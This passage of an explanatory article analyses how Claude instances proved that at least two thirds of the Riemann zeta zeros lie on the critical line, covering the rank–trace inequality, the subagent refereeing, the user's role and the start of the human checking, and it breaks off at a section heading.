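If the traces are large and the sum of the squares is small, then P must have high rank. A matrix of low rank has few nonzero eigenvalues, so its trace can be large only if some of them are large, which makes the sum of their squares very large.

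The proof starts by splitting Q into a positive part Q₊ and a negative part, so that Q = Q₊ − Q₋ and neither Q₊ nor Q₋ has negative eigenvalues. Expanding the square gives

‖P + Q‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖Q₊‖² + ‖Q₋‖² + 2 tr(PQ₊) − 2 tr(PQ₋).

The term 2 tr(PQ₊) is never negative, so omitting it can only lower the right-hand side. The obstacle is −2 tr(PQ₋), because the negative eigenvalues of the pairs could make this term cancel the contribution of the zeros on the line.

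John von Neumann's trace inequality limits this cancellation. List the eigenvalues of P in descending order as p₁, p₂, … and those of Q₋ as n₁, n₂, …. Then tr(PQ₋) is at most p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …, so the terms that involve only P and Q₋ add up to at least

(p₁ − n₁)² + (p₂ − n₂)² + ….

At most r of the p's are nonzero. For these positions, x² ≥ 2x − 1 with x = pᵢ − nᵢ gives a total of at least 2 tr P − 2 tr Q₋ − r, and the remaining squares cannot reduce it. For each positive eigenvalue q of Q, the inequality (q − 2)² ≥ 0 gives q² ≥ 4q − 4, so ‖Q₊‖² is at least 4 tr Q₊ − 4b. Adding the two bounds, and replacing −2 tr Q₋ with the smaller quantity −4 tr Q₋, gives

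‖P + Q‖² ≥ 2 tr P − r + 4 tr Q − 4b

which is the rank–trace inequality rearranged. This is the version of the proof in Claude's paper. The original by E2-pairs also relies on von Neumann's inequality but treats the positive eigenvalues of Q with Cauchy–Schwarz.

The connection with Montgomery's argument is clearest when there are no off-line pairs and the zeros are too far apart to affect one another. The eigenvalues of P are then the multiplicities m of the distinct zeros, and the inequality reduces to the sum of m² ≥ 2m − 1 over those zeros. For a simple zero both sides equal 1, and for a double zero they are 4 and 3. Because m² ≥ 2m − 1 holds for every real m, this step still works when interactions between zeros make the eigenvalues non-integers. Von Neumann's inequality lets the step be applied to the zeros on the line even when off-line pairs are present.

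### The count that gives two thirds

The server error interrupted E2-pairs before it applied the inequality to ζ, so the orchestrator was the first to write down two thirds as the conclusion. E2-pairs later resumed and derived the same number in a slightly different way.

Let P be the part of E2's matrix that comes from zeros on the critical line, and Q the part that comes from off-line pairs. As before, s is the number of distinct zeros on the line and p the number of distinct pairs. The rank of P is at most s, and Q has at most p positive eigenvalues, so

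s ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4p − ‖P + Q‖².

Nobody knows tr P or tr Q separately, but the primes determine their sum. Rewriting 2 tr P + 4 tr Q as 4(tr P + tr Q) − 2 tr P gives

s ≥ 4(tr P + tr Q) − (2 tr P + 4p) − ‖P + Q‖².

For large heights, the three terms on the right are as follows:

- **4N** comes from the trace. By E2's calculation, tr P + tr Q is about N.
- **2N** comes from counting the zeros. In the chosen units, tr P is at most the number of zeros on the line, counted with multiplicity. The p pairs contain at least 2p further zeros, so tr P + 2p is at most N, and 2 tr P + 4p is at most 2N.
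- **(4/3)N** is the sum of the squares. It is the same total that E2 had computed from the primes.

The result is

s ≥ 4N − 2N − (4/3)N = (2/3)N.

As a shortcut at this point, the orchestrator had proposed assuming that each pair contributes at least 2 to tr Q. That is true with an unlimited set of test functions, but the matrix uses a finite set covering a limited range of heights, so a pair near the end of the range, especially one far from the critical line, may contribute much less. E2-pairs avoided the problem by not estimating the pairs individually. It needed only an upper bound on tr P, which still holds for a finite set because removing test functions can only reduce the contribution of a zero on the line.

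E2-pairs also handled zeros outside the range with less work than E2's proof required. E2 had to ignore small eigenvalues that distant zeros might have produced. E2-pairs removed the distant zeros from the matrix before applying the inequality, and showed that this changed the two totals by a negligible amount.

The new bound is better for every useful number of primes. With λ defined as in E2's calculation, the proportion is 2 − 1/λ − λ/3:

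| λ | E2's bound | Bound from E2-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.319 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.589 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

Both bounds become positive once λ exceeds about 0.55. At λ = 0.9, E2's method gives a bound about equal to the 2020 record, while the new method's bound is well above it.

The two-thirds result still depended on E2's formula for the sum of the squares. In its report, E2-pairs repeated the warning that an error in this formula would invalidate both that result and the earlier one half.

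### Tests near height 1,000

E2-pairs tested its bound on the true zeros between heights 1,000 and 2,000, of which there are about 868. At λ = 1 it obtained 0.61N to 0.63N, depending on how smoothly the test functions ended. E2's bound gave 0.38N to 0.40N on the same data. All these zeros are on the line, so both bounds are correct, and the new one is closer to the true count. The new bound falls short of two thirds partly because the sum of the squares is still about 1.39N at these heights instead of 1.33N.

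But the comparison exaggerates the improvement. E2-pairs entered the numbers for P and Q separately, using the known fact that there are no off-line pairs in this range. A proof cannot assume this, and it also has to allow for about 50 zeros in the margins on either side of the range, as E2's figure did. When Claude recalculated the bound for its paper without that assumption, it got 0.49N to 0.51N, so the improvement over E2's method at this height is about 0.11N, not 0.23N. The effect of the margins disappears as the height increases, so it does not change the theorem.

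E2-pairs also tried invented arrangements of zeros. When it doubled every zero, the bound was −1.55N, which is true but useless. When it replaced every fourth zero with a pair very close to the line, the bound was 0.12N, although the true number on the line was 0.53N. Moving these pairs further from the line made the bound negative, because the sum of the squares increased. The bound never exceeded the true number. Since the inequality was proved, these tests could only have revealed a mistake in the program or in how E2-pairs had applied the inequality.

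### Why these two totals cannot give more

E2-pairs found an arrangement of zeros for which the bound is exact. The arrangement consists of 2N/3 simple zeros on the line and N/6 off-line pairs extremely close to the line, all spaced so that they do not affect one another. Each simple zero has eigenvalue 1, and each pair has eigenvalues very close to 2 and 0.

| | Number | Zeros | Sum of eigenvalues | Sum of squares |
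|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple zeros on the line | 2N/3 | 2N/3 | 2N/3 | 2N/3 |
| Close off-line pairs | N/6 | N/3 | N/3 | 2N/3 |
| Total | | N | N | 4N/3 |

The totals match those the primes give for ζ. An argument that uses only these totals and the general form of the contributions from zeros and pairs cannot rule out this arrangement, so it cannot prove a proportion above two thirds. There is no evidence that the zeros of ζ are arranged like this at any height.

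Replacing each close pair with a double zero on the line leaves the eigenvalues almost unchanged. This gives the worst case in Montgomery's argument, with 2N/3 simple zeros and N/6 double ones, which is why the same fraction appears in both theorems. In its brief, the orchestrator had called these close pairs "the true enemy" because no method that uses only the matrix can distinguish them from double zeros.

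Changing the test functions changes the totals, so it can still improve the constant slightly. With the Montgomery–Taylor choice, the sum of the squares falls from 1.3333N to 1.3275N, and the bound rises to 2 − 1.3275 = 0.6725. E2-pairs expected this to give about 0.67 but left it to rh-E2-kernel.

### Which forecasts held

The brief contained several predictions about what would and would not work:

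| Forecast by the orchestrator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Negative eigenvalues alone cannot help against pairs close to the line | Correct, because the negative eigenvalue of such a pair is almost zero |
| Adding up a separate minimum for each pair will fail | Correct, because cross terms can be negative |
| Two thirds is a realistic target for the method | Correct |
| Interactions between zeros destroy the advantage of whole numbers | True of individual eigenvalues, but not of the sum of squares |
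| Higher moments are the most promising approach | Wrong |

E2-pairs never calculated the higher moments, although the brief had made them its main task, and it gave a reason for rejecting each one. The sum of the cubes does not help because a very small number of enormous eigenvalues could give it almost any value while barely changing the other two totals, and nobody knew enough about ζ to rule them out. The sum of the fourth powers would help, but the available methods can compute it only when λ is below 1/2. The matrix then has fewer than N/2 rows, too few to prove that any zeros are on the line.

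Claude's paper reaches the same conclusion, though it gives a narrower range for the cubes than E2-pairs did (λ below 2/3 instead of 1). The orchestrator had correctly traced the gap between one half and two thirds to the lost whole-number structure, but it looked to more data about the primes for a fix, while E2-pairs needed no new data.

E2-pairs itself misjudged what the argument showed about simple zeros. The orchestrator had asked whether it also showed that two thirds of the zeros are both simple and on the line. E2-pairs answered "distinct, not simple" and claimed only one third for simple zeros. It reasoned that if there are 2N/3 distinct zeros on the line, half of them might be double, which would leave N/3 simple ones.

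That worst case cannot occur. With N/3 simple zeros and N/3 double zeros on the line, the sum of the squares would be at least N/3 + 4N/3 = (5/3)N, which exceeds the upper bound of (4/3)N derived from the primes. E2-pairs had combined two bounds whose worst cases cannot occur together, much as E2 had done the night before. It tried to make fuller use of the multiplicities but could not fit them into its proof. Other instances of Claude later obtained two thirds for simple zeros from the same inequality.

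## How subagents tried to refute the claims

Two and a half minutes after receiving E2's claim of one half, the orchestrator told Sumner that "this is an extraordinary claim and my prior is that it's wrong". Mathematicians had needed about 80 years to get from Selberg's small constant to five twelfths, and E2 claimed to have passed that record in an evening with a short argument. Anthropic suggests in its announcement that Claude may have been sceptical because its training had taught it that open problems are difficult and AI models are limited.

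### Where the orchestrator expected an error

The messages that Anthropic published with E2's transcript show that the orchestrator treated two steps as possible errors. The main concern was distant zeros, because a zero still adds a full positive square even when the test functions give it a weight of only 10⁻⁵⁰. If many of the positive eigenvalues came from such zeros, E2's count would provide no information about the zeros inside the chosen range.

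E2 had anticipated this objection by counting only eigenvalues above a threshold θ. Its final message included θ without explaining it, and the orchestrator, which had not yet opened E2's proof, left the symbol out when it restated the inequality for Sumner. E2 had therefore already answered part of the objection, but somebody still had to check its estimate.

The orchestrator also questioned the figure of three quarters for the positive eigenvalues, because it thought E2's calculation with the primes might depend on a hidden assumption as strong as the Riemann hypothesis.

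The orchestrator launched referees A, B and C, kept them from reading each other's work, and assigned each one a particular way the proof might fail. In the paper that Alpöge and Furman verified, Claude recommends this over asking a reviewer to "check the proof". A reviewer with a general assignment can approve an argument because it is plausible, but one who has to make a specific step fail must either construct a counterexample or explain why there can't be one.

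The orchestrator also decided in advance that if all three referees failed to find an error, it would have a new subagent prove the central step again from scratch before saying anything stronger to Sumner. Until then, it told him, "I am not telling you half the zeros are on the line."

Anthropic has not published the referees' briefs or the verdicts of A and B, so readers have only Claude's summaries of those two reviews.

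### Distant zeros, primes and pairs

Referee A checked whether the distant zeros could distort the count. If they could, it was to build an artificial arrangement of zeros that showed this. It found no such effect.

Referee B examined the prime side, where E2 had to bound the terms that come from pairs of different prime powers. One standard tool for such problems is the Brun–Titchmarsh inequality, which needs no unproved hypothesis but can overestimate the number of primes in a short interval by a factor of two or more. An extra factor of two would have ruined the result. In E2's formula for the sum of the squared eigenvalues, the primes contribute N/3 at λ = 1. If they contributed 2N/3 instead, the sum would be (5/3)N, the guaranteed number of positive eigenvalues would fall to (3/5)N, and the proportion of zeros on the line would be

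2 × 3/5 − 1 = 1/5

which is less than half the old record.

B found that E2's calculation did not need the Brun–Titchmarsh inequality. The sum reduces to a mean-value theorem of Montgomery and Vaughan, and the terms from different prime powers are smaller than the main term by a power of T. This argument introduces no additional constant and does not assume the Riemann hypothesis.

Referee C checked the linear algebra, especially the claim that an off-line pair supplies only one positive square. The orchestrator doubted this claim because the zeros of ζ are also symmetric about the real axis, so every off-line pair has a mirror image at negative height. The orchestrator wanted to know whether the group of four still gave the right count. C tested artificial arrangements, including degenerate ones, and always found at most one positive square per pair. It also wrote its own program for the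 explicit formula and, using actual zeros of ζ, obtained 0.744 for the ratio that E2 had predicted would approach 0.750.

C wrote in its verdict that the linear algebra "survives", but warned that the whole claim now rested on the two totals from the primes. It recognised E2's calculation of these totals as a theorem that Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh published in 2024. C wrote that this made the claim much harder to dismiss as too strong to be new.

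### The test on control functions

C also applied the method to the Davenport–Heilbronn function and to an Epstein zeta function. The analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is false for both. An Epstein zeta function adds up terms such as 1/(m² + 5n²)ˢ over all pairs of integers m and n except (0, 0).

A computer can locate the zeros of these functions up to a moderate height and count how many lie on the line. E2's method would have been wrong if it had "proved" a larger proportion than the true one, but it gave a smaller proportion for both functions.

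Claude attributes this to the functions' coefficients, which grow too fast for the step that evaluates the prime side. Larger coefficients increase the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which lowers the number of positive eigenvalues that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can guarantee. Claude writes elsewhere in the paper that these functions satisfy the same inputs as ζ, but that can be true only of the general formulas, not of the total (4/3)N.

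The test was a reasonable check on the linear algebra, because a mistake in counting the pairs could have produced an impossible proportion. It is weaker evidence for the constant one half, because the sum over primes behaves differently for ζ and an error there could have gone unnoticed in the control functions. Claude overstates the test's importance when it writes that E2's idea survived "precisely because the controls under-certified", since many incorrect arguments would also give a bound that is too low.

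### The false premise in E2's proof

Referees A, B and C found no fatal error but listed five technical gaps. The orchestrator launched a fourth referee, D, to close them.

The most serious gap concerned the overlaps between E2's test functions. Let M be the matrix whose entries measure the overlap between each pair of test functions. If the functions were exactly perpendicular and had the same length, M would be a multiple of the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues would be equal. E2 had assumed this was nearly true.

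It is false for the smoothed functions that E2 used. If there are 1,000 functions and the smoothing takes up a tenth of each one's length, about 100 of the eigenvalues of M are spread between zero and half their normal size. Converting to perpendicular coordinates involves dividing by the square roots of these eigenvalues, which can magnify small errors enormously when some of the eigenvalues are almost zero.

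The solution was to skip the conversion, as E2 had done in its numerical work, so the proof doesn't need M. D wrote the rule in capitals, "NEVER orthonormalise", and the published paper follows it.

D also replaced an approximate formula for sums over the test functions with an exact one, and wrote out the error terms for the smoothing and the distant zeros. At T = 2,000, the traces from its revised formula matched those computed from actual zeros to within about 0.0003. None of the repairs changed the constant. D concluded that the theorem held "at exactly 1/2", provided the main terms on the prime side were correct.

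### Checking the literature and starting again

E2's main concern was that its argument was "too strong to be new". According to Anthropic, subagents downloaded 54 papers from the preprint server arXiv to check whether anyone had already proved the result.

The subagents found most of the ingredients, including the 2024 theorem and Bombieri's work on the negative eigenvalues, but no earlier work that compared the number of positive eigenvalues with Montgomery's total. Goldston and Suriajaya had described removing the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's proof as an open problem.

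This answered half of E2's worry. The argument looked too easy because other people had already done the difficult analysis, and the new part was some short linear algebra. A search cannot rule out an earlier proof, but one was less likely because two specialists had recently called the problem open.

The search missed Ki and Lee's work on distinct zeros, so in the published paper Claude understated the previous record. No later reviewer, including the human ones, caught the mistake.

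A different subagent carried out the re-derivation that the orchestrator had promised. It received the statement of the prime-side formula and none of the earlier files. It proved the formula in two ways, using different test functions:

- In one version, it chose functions that are exactly perpendicular, so the problem with M never arises.
- In the other, it kept E2's kind of smoothing but discarded the directions in which M has small eigenvalues.

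Both proofs gave E2's constant. The subagent could not prove the formula for E2's original construction, which kept those directions. It called that case "undecided by the method" and explained that proving it would require much stronger bounds on the size of certain sums over primes. E2's constant was therefore correct, but nobody in the session could complete its proof as written.

By 08:41 the orchestrator had changed its assessment and told Sumner that they appeared to have a record-setting result "under six layers of hostile review". The six layers were presumably the four referees, the literature search and the re-derivation.

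### Referees X and Y on two thirds

The claim of two thirds raised a new suspicion, because Montgomery had obtained the same constant in 1973 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The orchestrator told Sumner that the match was either what removing the hypothesis should give or "a sign something is secretly circular". If one step of the new proof had rested on an unstated assumption that all the zeros were on the line, the proof would have reproduced Montgomery's theorem and its constant.

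Referees X and Y worked on different parts of the claim. X looked for flaws in how E2-pairs had applied its inequality to the zeros. The orchestrator asked X to construct arrangements of off-line pairs whose effects on one another nearly cancel, because these were the most likely to invalidate the count.

Y had to prove the rank–trace inequality from its bare statement before reading anything else, and then try to find a counterexample. The inequality is well suited to such a search, because anyone can choose two matrices P and Q and calculate both sides of

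r ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖².

Two small examples show why random matrices are not enough. Suppose that P has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0, and that Q has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 2, in the direction where P is zero. Then r = 2 and b = 1, and the right-hand side is

4 + 8 − 4 − 6 = 2

so the two sides are equal. If P instead has one nonzero eigenvalue, 3, and Q has one in a perpendicular direction, 1, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is

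6 + 4 − 4 − 10 = −4.

Most random choices resemble the second example and satisfy the inequality by a wide margin. They would also satisfy many slightly different inequalities that are false. For a stricter test, the program can adjust the matrices step by step to shrink the margin until it finds a violation or can't shrink the margin any further.

According to Claude's paper, the two referees tested the inequality on 100,000 random instances and several hundred optimised ones and found no violation. Both also proved it independently. One organised the argument differently, but both proofs rely on von Neumann's trace inequality, as the original does. A script published with the paper tests another 20,000 random instances and uses symbolic algebra to confirm the main constants, including the 4/3, but it does not check the error terms.

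The proofs are much stronger evidence than the tests, because an inequality can fail in a tiny region that a random search misses. A reader can also check a short proof line by line. The tests are useful because a counterexample would have shown at once that the proof contained a mistake.

X and Y also identified when the two sides of the inequality are equal. The arrangement of simple zeros and close off-line pairs that E2-pairs had found comes arbitrarily near to equality, and it explains the match with Montgomery's constant without circular reasoning. X and Y concluded that E2-pairs had applied the inequality correctly, given the formula for the prime side.

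### How review strengthened the theorem

E2-pairs had reported that its argument would not give two thirds for simple zeros on the line, or five sixths for distinct zeros anywhere in the strip. The orchestrator accepted this and passed it on to Sumner.

The instances of Claude that later refereed the draft paper obtained both results from the same inequality by dividing the matrix differently. E2-pairs had put every zero on the line into P. The later referees kept only the simple ones there:

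| Type of zero | Division by E2-pairs | Division by the later referees | Contribution to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, on the line | P | P | 1 |
| Multiple, on the line | P | Q | At least 2 |
| Off-line pair | Q | Q | At least 2 |

This works because a multiple zero on the line, like an off-line pair, supplies one positive eigenvalue and adds at least two to N.

Let s₁ be the number of simple zeros on the line, s₂ the number of distinct multiple zeros on the line, and p the number of distinct off-line pairs. P now has rank at most s₁ and trace at most s₁, while Q has at most s₂ + p positive eigenvalues. The sum of the two traces is still about N, and the sum of the squares is still about (4/3)N. Putting these into the inequality gives

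3s₁ + 4s₂ + 4p ≥ 4N − (4/3)N = (8/3)N.

Counting the zeros gives N ≥ s₁ + 2s₂ + 2p, so 4s₂ + 4p is at most 2N − 2s₁. Substituting this into the previous line leaves

s₁ ≥ (2/3)N

which is the result for simple zeros.

For distinct zeros, let D = s₁ + s₂ + p. The left-hand side of the first inequality is 4D − s₁, and s₁ is at least (2/3)N, so

4D ≥ (8/3)N + (2/3)N = (10/3)N

and D is at least (5/6)N. The true number of distinct zeros may be even larger, since D counts each off-line pair once although it consists of two distinct zeros.

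Dividing the matrix differently was enough to make these improvements on the draft, without new information about the primes or a new theorem about matrices. E2-pairs had looked for a stronger inequality instead.

### The decision to stop

Before the later referees made these improvements, Claude had decided it should stop reviewing its own work. After ten "independent passes", it judged that the result was probably true and that it was "past the point where more of me looking at it adds information". It said the argument needed a human analytic number theorist.

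The appendix does not list the ten passes. Referees A to D, X and Y, the literature search and the re-derivation make eight. The other two may include the orchestrator's own line-by-line check of the inequality.

Claude had good reasons to stop. The referees had examined each part of the proof, and further approvals from the same model would have added little confidence. But its statement was too strong, because additional instances improved two of the three main results, though they did not change the verdict on whether the original argument was correct.

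### What copies of one model can miss

The session is good evidence that copies of a model can correct one another. The orchestrator and E2 were the same trained model but began with opposite opinions of the claim. The reviewers found a false premise in E2's proof and showed how to repair the proof. E2 had missed this flaw when listing the proof's weak points, and the orchestrator had not suspected it.

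That example shows a weakness in giving each referee a single target. The orchestrator chose the targets, and the step that needed repair was not among them. The referees noticed the gap because they read beyond their assignments. The re-derivation also helped guard against this weakness, because a subagent that has never seen the original proof does not work from its division into steps.

Copies can also miss the same things. E2-pairs and the orchestrator both thought that two thirds was out of reach for simple zeros. The draft still contained the weaker figures, so X and Y apparently did not correct them. This shared mistake made the theorem weaker than it could have been, but one in the other direction could have left a false theorem undetected.

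A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose that each reviewer has an even chance of overlooking a particular error. If their chances are independent, all ten will overlook it with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

But suppose one error in ten is of a kind the model never recognises. Then at least 10% of errors will survive, no matter how many copies read the proof. This figure is hypothetical, and one session cannot show the true proportion.

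The claims depended most heavily on the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and E2's calculation of it matched the theorem that four mathematicians had published two years earlier. This match was better evidence for the step than another approval by Claude, because the mathematicians had proved the theorem without using the model.

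## What the user directed during the session

Claude did the mathematics, wrote the briefs and organised the review. Sumner chose the goal, restarted the work when it had stalled and, on the morning of 4 August, asked for more than one half. Anthropic's published excerpts from the 15 hours in which the theorem emerged contain four messages from him, totalling 27 words, while the orchestrator's briefs for E2 and E2-pairs ran to more than 18,000 characters.

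### The opening exchange

The second session began about ten days after the first, in a new conversation, so Claude had no memory of the earlier work and could only read the files on the machine. Roughly a thousand short-lived agents had produced those files, according to Anthropic's published history of the session.

Sumner told Claude to "resume your work on solving the Riemann Hypothesis" and said that it needed to take "a big leap of faith" in its capabilities. Claude replied that the lack of a partial proof among the 106 surviving ideas was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". It also said that it would not report the hypothesis as solved, in that session or any other, unless a proof survived the same adversarial review. Appendix C of the paper that Alpöge and Furman verified quotes the exchange.

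Sumner, who wanted a serious attempt, pressed Claude again, saying "you need to believe in yourself". Claude then agreed to work at full strength without lowering its standard of proof, on the condition that it report honestly.

Nothing in the software enforced this agreement, but Claude kept to it when Sumner was more optimistic than the results justified. On the morning of 4 August, for example, he reminded it that he still expected a proof of the full hypothesis. The orchestrator replied that no argument of the kind it had been using could prove it, even one that placed 99% of the zeros on the line. It had six explicit models in which such arguments apply and the hypothesis is false. It promised to keep trying whenever he asked, and not to claim a proof before it had one.

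### The messages in order

The table lists Sumner's messages and requests by function. Quotation marks indicate his own words.

| Message or request | Function | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| "take a real stab" at the hypothesis | Sets the goal | The first session and its 650 failed ideas |
| "resume your work…" | Restarts the work after failure | Claude's assessment of the 106 ideas |
| "you need to believe in yourself" | Encourages | Claude agrees to a second attempt |
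| "explore new frontiers" | Asks for a broader search | Subagents told to invent methods or try distant areas |
| Three mathematical ideas | Suggests methods | N2, N3 and N4, all unsuccessful |
| What steps would bring a proof closer? | Asks for a plan | The ladder of six rungs |
| "Let's do all rungs now" | Chooses among options | R0 to R4 |
| "c and then let's come up with more ideas and directions" | Chooses an option and asks for more | R2c, then the seven directions that included E2 |
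| "Push it to ⅔" | Sets a new target | E2-kernel and E2-pairs |
| "I'm going to you to solve RH though. Just FYI." | Repeats the original goal | The orchestrator explains why its methods cannot reach it |
| "Keep going" | Encourages | More subagents on other lines of research |

Appendix C also quotes "you are the world's most capable model" as an example of his encouragement, without saying when he wrote it.

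Sumner's early interruption affected the mathematics more than most of these messages did, because it cancelled two subagents that the orchestrator never relaunched under their original names. His reason is unclear, but he may have wanted to redirect the search towards newer ideas, since "explore new frontiers" came in the same half hour.

His three suggestions were surprisingly technical for somebody who is not a mathematician:

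- N2 tried to combine Lee–Yang theory with the study of stable polynomials, whose zeros all avoid a certain region of the complex plane.
- N3 looked for a way to represent the zeta function as a model of a magnet, so that Lee–Yang theory would force its zeros onto the critical line.
- N4 studied the Deuring–Heilbronn phenomenon, in which one badly placed zero pushes other zeros away. It asked whether a single zero off the line would constrain the others enough to produce a contradiction.

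N2 and N3 found that their methods could not work, and N4 only reproduced known results. None of the three contributed a step to the theorem. According to Claude's history, the three assignments grew from "seeds" that Sumner offered, but it does not quote the seeds, so the orchestrator may have supplied much of the detail.

### Two choices that led to E2

Sumner's instruction, "Let's do all rungs now," turned out to be important. The orchestrator had told him that the lowest three rungs could produce theorems or tools, while the highest two were a moonshot. If he had picked only the lower rungs, as he reasonably could have, the orchestrator might never have launched R4, whose failed attempt on the fourth rung supplied the idea for E2.

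Sumner chose R4 because he accepted everything on offer, including the part least likely to work, not because of its mathematics. This is the best example in the record of a user affecting the result by being willing to spend effort on unlikely ideas.

In his message of 21:10 UTC on 3 August, the user chose option "c", the open question about discrete Beurling systems. That choice led to R2c and had no effect on the theorem. The rest of the message mattered more because it prompted the orchestrator to propose new directions.

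Sumner had almost no part in choosing E2. The orchestrator listed the directions and launched E2 less than four minutes later, without waiting for his approval.

### "Push it to ⅔"

By 08:24 on 4 August, when Sumner typed "Push it to ⅔", the claim of one half had survived several reviews.

Appendix C describes this as a question about whether the constant "could be pushed further", but the transcript shows an instruction with a specific number. The difference matters because the orchestrator used that number in its brief for E2-pairs, where it worked out which intermediate results would give exactly two thirds. This calculation drew its attention to the role of whole-number multiplicities in Montgomery's argument.

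Two thirds was also almost the best target available, and E2-pairs could not have reached 70% with its method. Sumner may not have chosen the number alone. According to a diagram in Claude's history, the orchestrator "had guessed the push when asked", which suggests that the two had discussed a next target before he typed the message.

Without Sumner's message asking it to improve on one half, Claude would most likely have written a paper proving one half, which would still have been a record. E2 had reported that one half was the limit without new information, and the orchestrator was already preparing a paper with that figure. The orchestrator clearly could have tried to improve the figure unprompted, since it identified two ways of doing so within eight and a half minutes of the request.

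He typed his reminder about the full hypothesis at 08:28, while the orchestrator was still answering his previous message, so Claude Code queued it. The orchestrator answered it at 08:41, after launching both subagents for two thirds.

Most of the effort still went to the original goal. The orchestrator launched 16 more subagents after E2-pairs, according to a comparison of Claude's list of all 60 launches with the list of agents that E2-pairs received. Five checked or extended the theorem, and the other 11 returned to the Riemann hypothesis or to the positivity of the Weil form. The conversation lasted 54 hours, and Claude reached the final draft of its paper about 16 hours before the end.

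### Three descriptions of Sumner's role

Anthropic writes in its announcement that Sumner's input was "mostly limited to sending Claude messages of encouragement" and that he left the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic kept this wording when it updated the post on 13 August.

The first claim may be true of the number of messages. The transcript accounts for every message Sumner typed between 08:24 and 12:15 on 4 August. Only one of the three, "Keep going", was pure encouragement, but three messages are too few to represent a session of more than two days. The claim is misleading about his influence, though, because the messages with the largest consequences were requests and decisions. The statement about mathematical choices is also slightly too strong, given his three suggestions and his choice of two thirds.

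Press coverage made the user's role look even smaller. Howlett wrote that Claude's "human tenders did little more than offer words of encouragement", but he cited Anthropic's post, so his article is not independent evidence. He also wrote, incorrectly, that Claude quickly gave up on the Riemann hypothesis and turned to a similar question. E2 reported one half about 25 hours into the second session, as a by-product of trying to limit the exceptions to the hypothesis.

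The title page of Claude's paper states that Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation", and the revised version signed by Alpöge and Furman repeats the phrase. He did pose the problem, although the paper solves a different one. "Guided" is accurate if it means that he decided when to widen the search, when to look for new ideas and when to aim higher. He did not suggest the successful method or correct mistakes.

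The acknowledgments in the first version give Sumner the most credit. Claude thanks him for his "questions, encouragement, and insistence on a genuine attempt" and calls him the paper's human co-author "in every meaningful sense". He deserves thanks, because without him there would have been no session and no paper. But mathematicians normally expect an author to have contributed to the argument and to be able to defend it, so the same paper's title page gives the most accurate of the three descriptions. It attributes the argument and its verification to Claude, and says that two mathematicians who studied the result later take responsibility for communicating it.

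### What "autonomous" covers

Anthropic's transcripts describe both E2 and the session around it as autonomous. The word is accurate for E2, which received a brief from the orchestrator and then worked for more than three and a half hours without a message from anyone. E2-pairs received one message during its run, also from the orchestrator.

The orchestrator made many important decisions without asking Sumner. It chose E2's objective, designed the reviews and restarted E2-pairs after the server error. It appears to have worked through the night of 3–4 August without him. The published excerpts contain no message from him between 21:10 and 08:24, though they omit many records, so he may have written something in between. He did not need to write, because each subagent sent a notification when it finished, which let the orchestrator act again. Claude also volunteered to write the paper.

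Once the subagents had finished and their notifications stopped, nothing prompted the orchestrator to act until Sumner wrote again. The session had roughly reached that point on the evening of 3 August, and without his request for more ideas, the search would probably have ended with nothing to publish. "Autonomous" is therefore a fair description of the mathematics, the briefs and the review, but not of the goal, the decision to continue or the attempt to go beyond one half.

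Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Howlett that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research, rather than just solve specific problems that people give it. The one-half result supports his view well because nobody had asked for it, but the two-thirds result is closer to the solution of a specific problem because Sumner had named the number in advance.

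### Whether encouragement helped

According to Anthropic's post, Sumner's encouragement "seems to have helped" Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make meaningful progress. In Appendix C, Claude makes the narrower claim that encouragement was useful because it "licensed breadth", but could not replace verification. Claude presents this as an observation from a single case.

The record fits Claude's version better. Sumner's insistence led Claude to open 13 lines of research within half an hour of deciding that it had no partial proof to build on, but there is little sign that he changed what Claude believed. A day later the orchestrator still expected E2's claim to be wrong, and this doubt was valuable because it led to the reviews.

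The two subagents that made the discovery never saw the user's encouragement. The orchestrator's brief for E2-pairs opened with "Research mathematician, maximal effort, precise target", which also asks for a serious attempt, but it contained no praise or appeal to self-belief.

The effect of encouragement is also hard to separate from that of a simple instruction to continue. "Keep going" expresses confidence, but it also gives the orchestrator a new turn in which to launch subagents, so "continue" might have had the same effect.

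In a footnote, Anthropic adds that a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. In the example, the determinant is always 1 and the reverse map sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

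Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a different model, Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample on 19 July 2026 while Alpöge was using it. According to Fortune (2026), the determinant of the new map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so no map can reverse it. In this case, too, people chose the question, which Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested to Alpöge.

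This second success is weak evidence that encouragement works, because Anthropic does not report how often Claude fails after similar prompts or succeeds without them. Encouragement also carried less risk in the Jacobian case. If it had made Claude overconfident, a direct calculation would have exposed a false counterexample, whereas an error in a long proof about the zeta function could have been much harder to find.

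To test the effect of encouragement properly, researchers could start many sessions from the same files, then send encouraging messages to half of them and a neutral "continue" to the others at the same points. They could compare how many directions the orchestrator explored, how many false claims it made and how many results survived review. Anthropic has reported no comparison of this kind. Important theorems are rare, so detecting a difference in discoveries might take very many sessions, but a difference in breadth or false claims should show up in far fewer.

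## How people and Lean checked the result

Claude ended its own review by recommending that a human number theorist examine the proof. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, did so, while their colleague Eric Easley worked with Claude on a version of the proof for Lean.

### The mathematicians who read the proof

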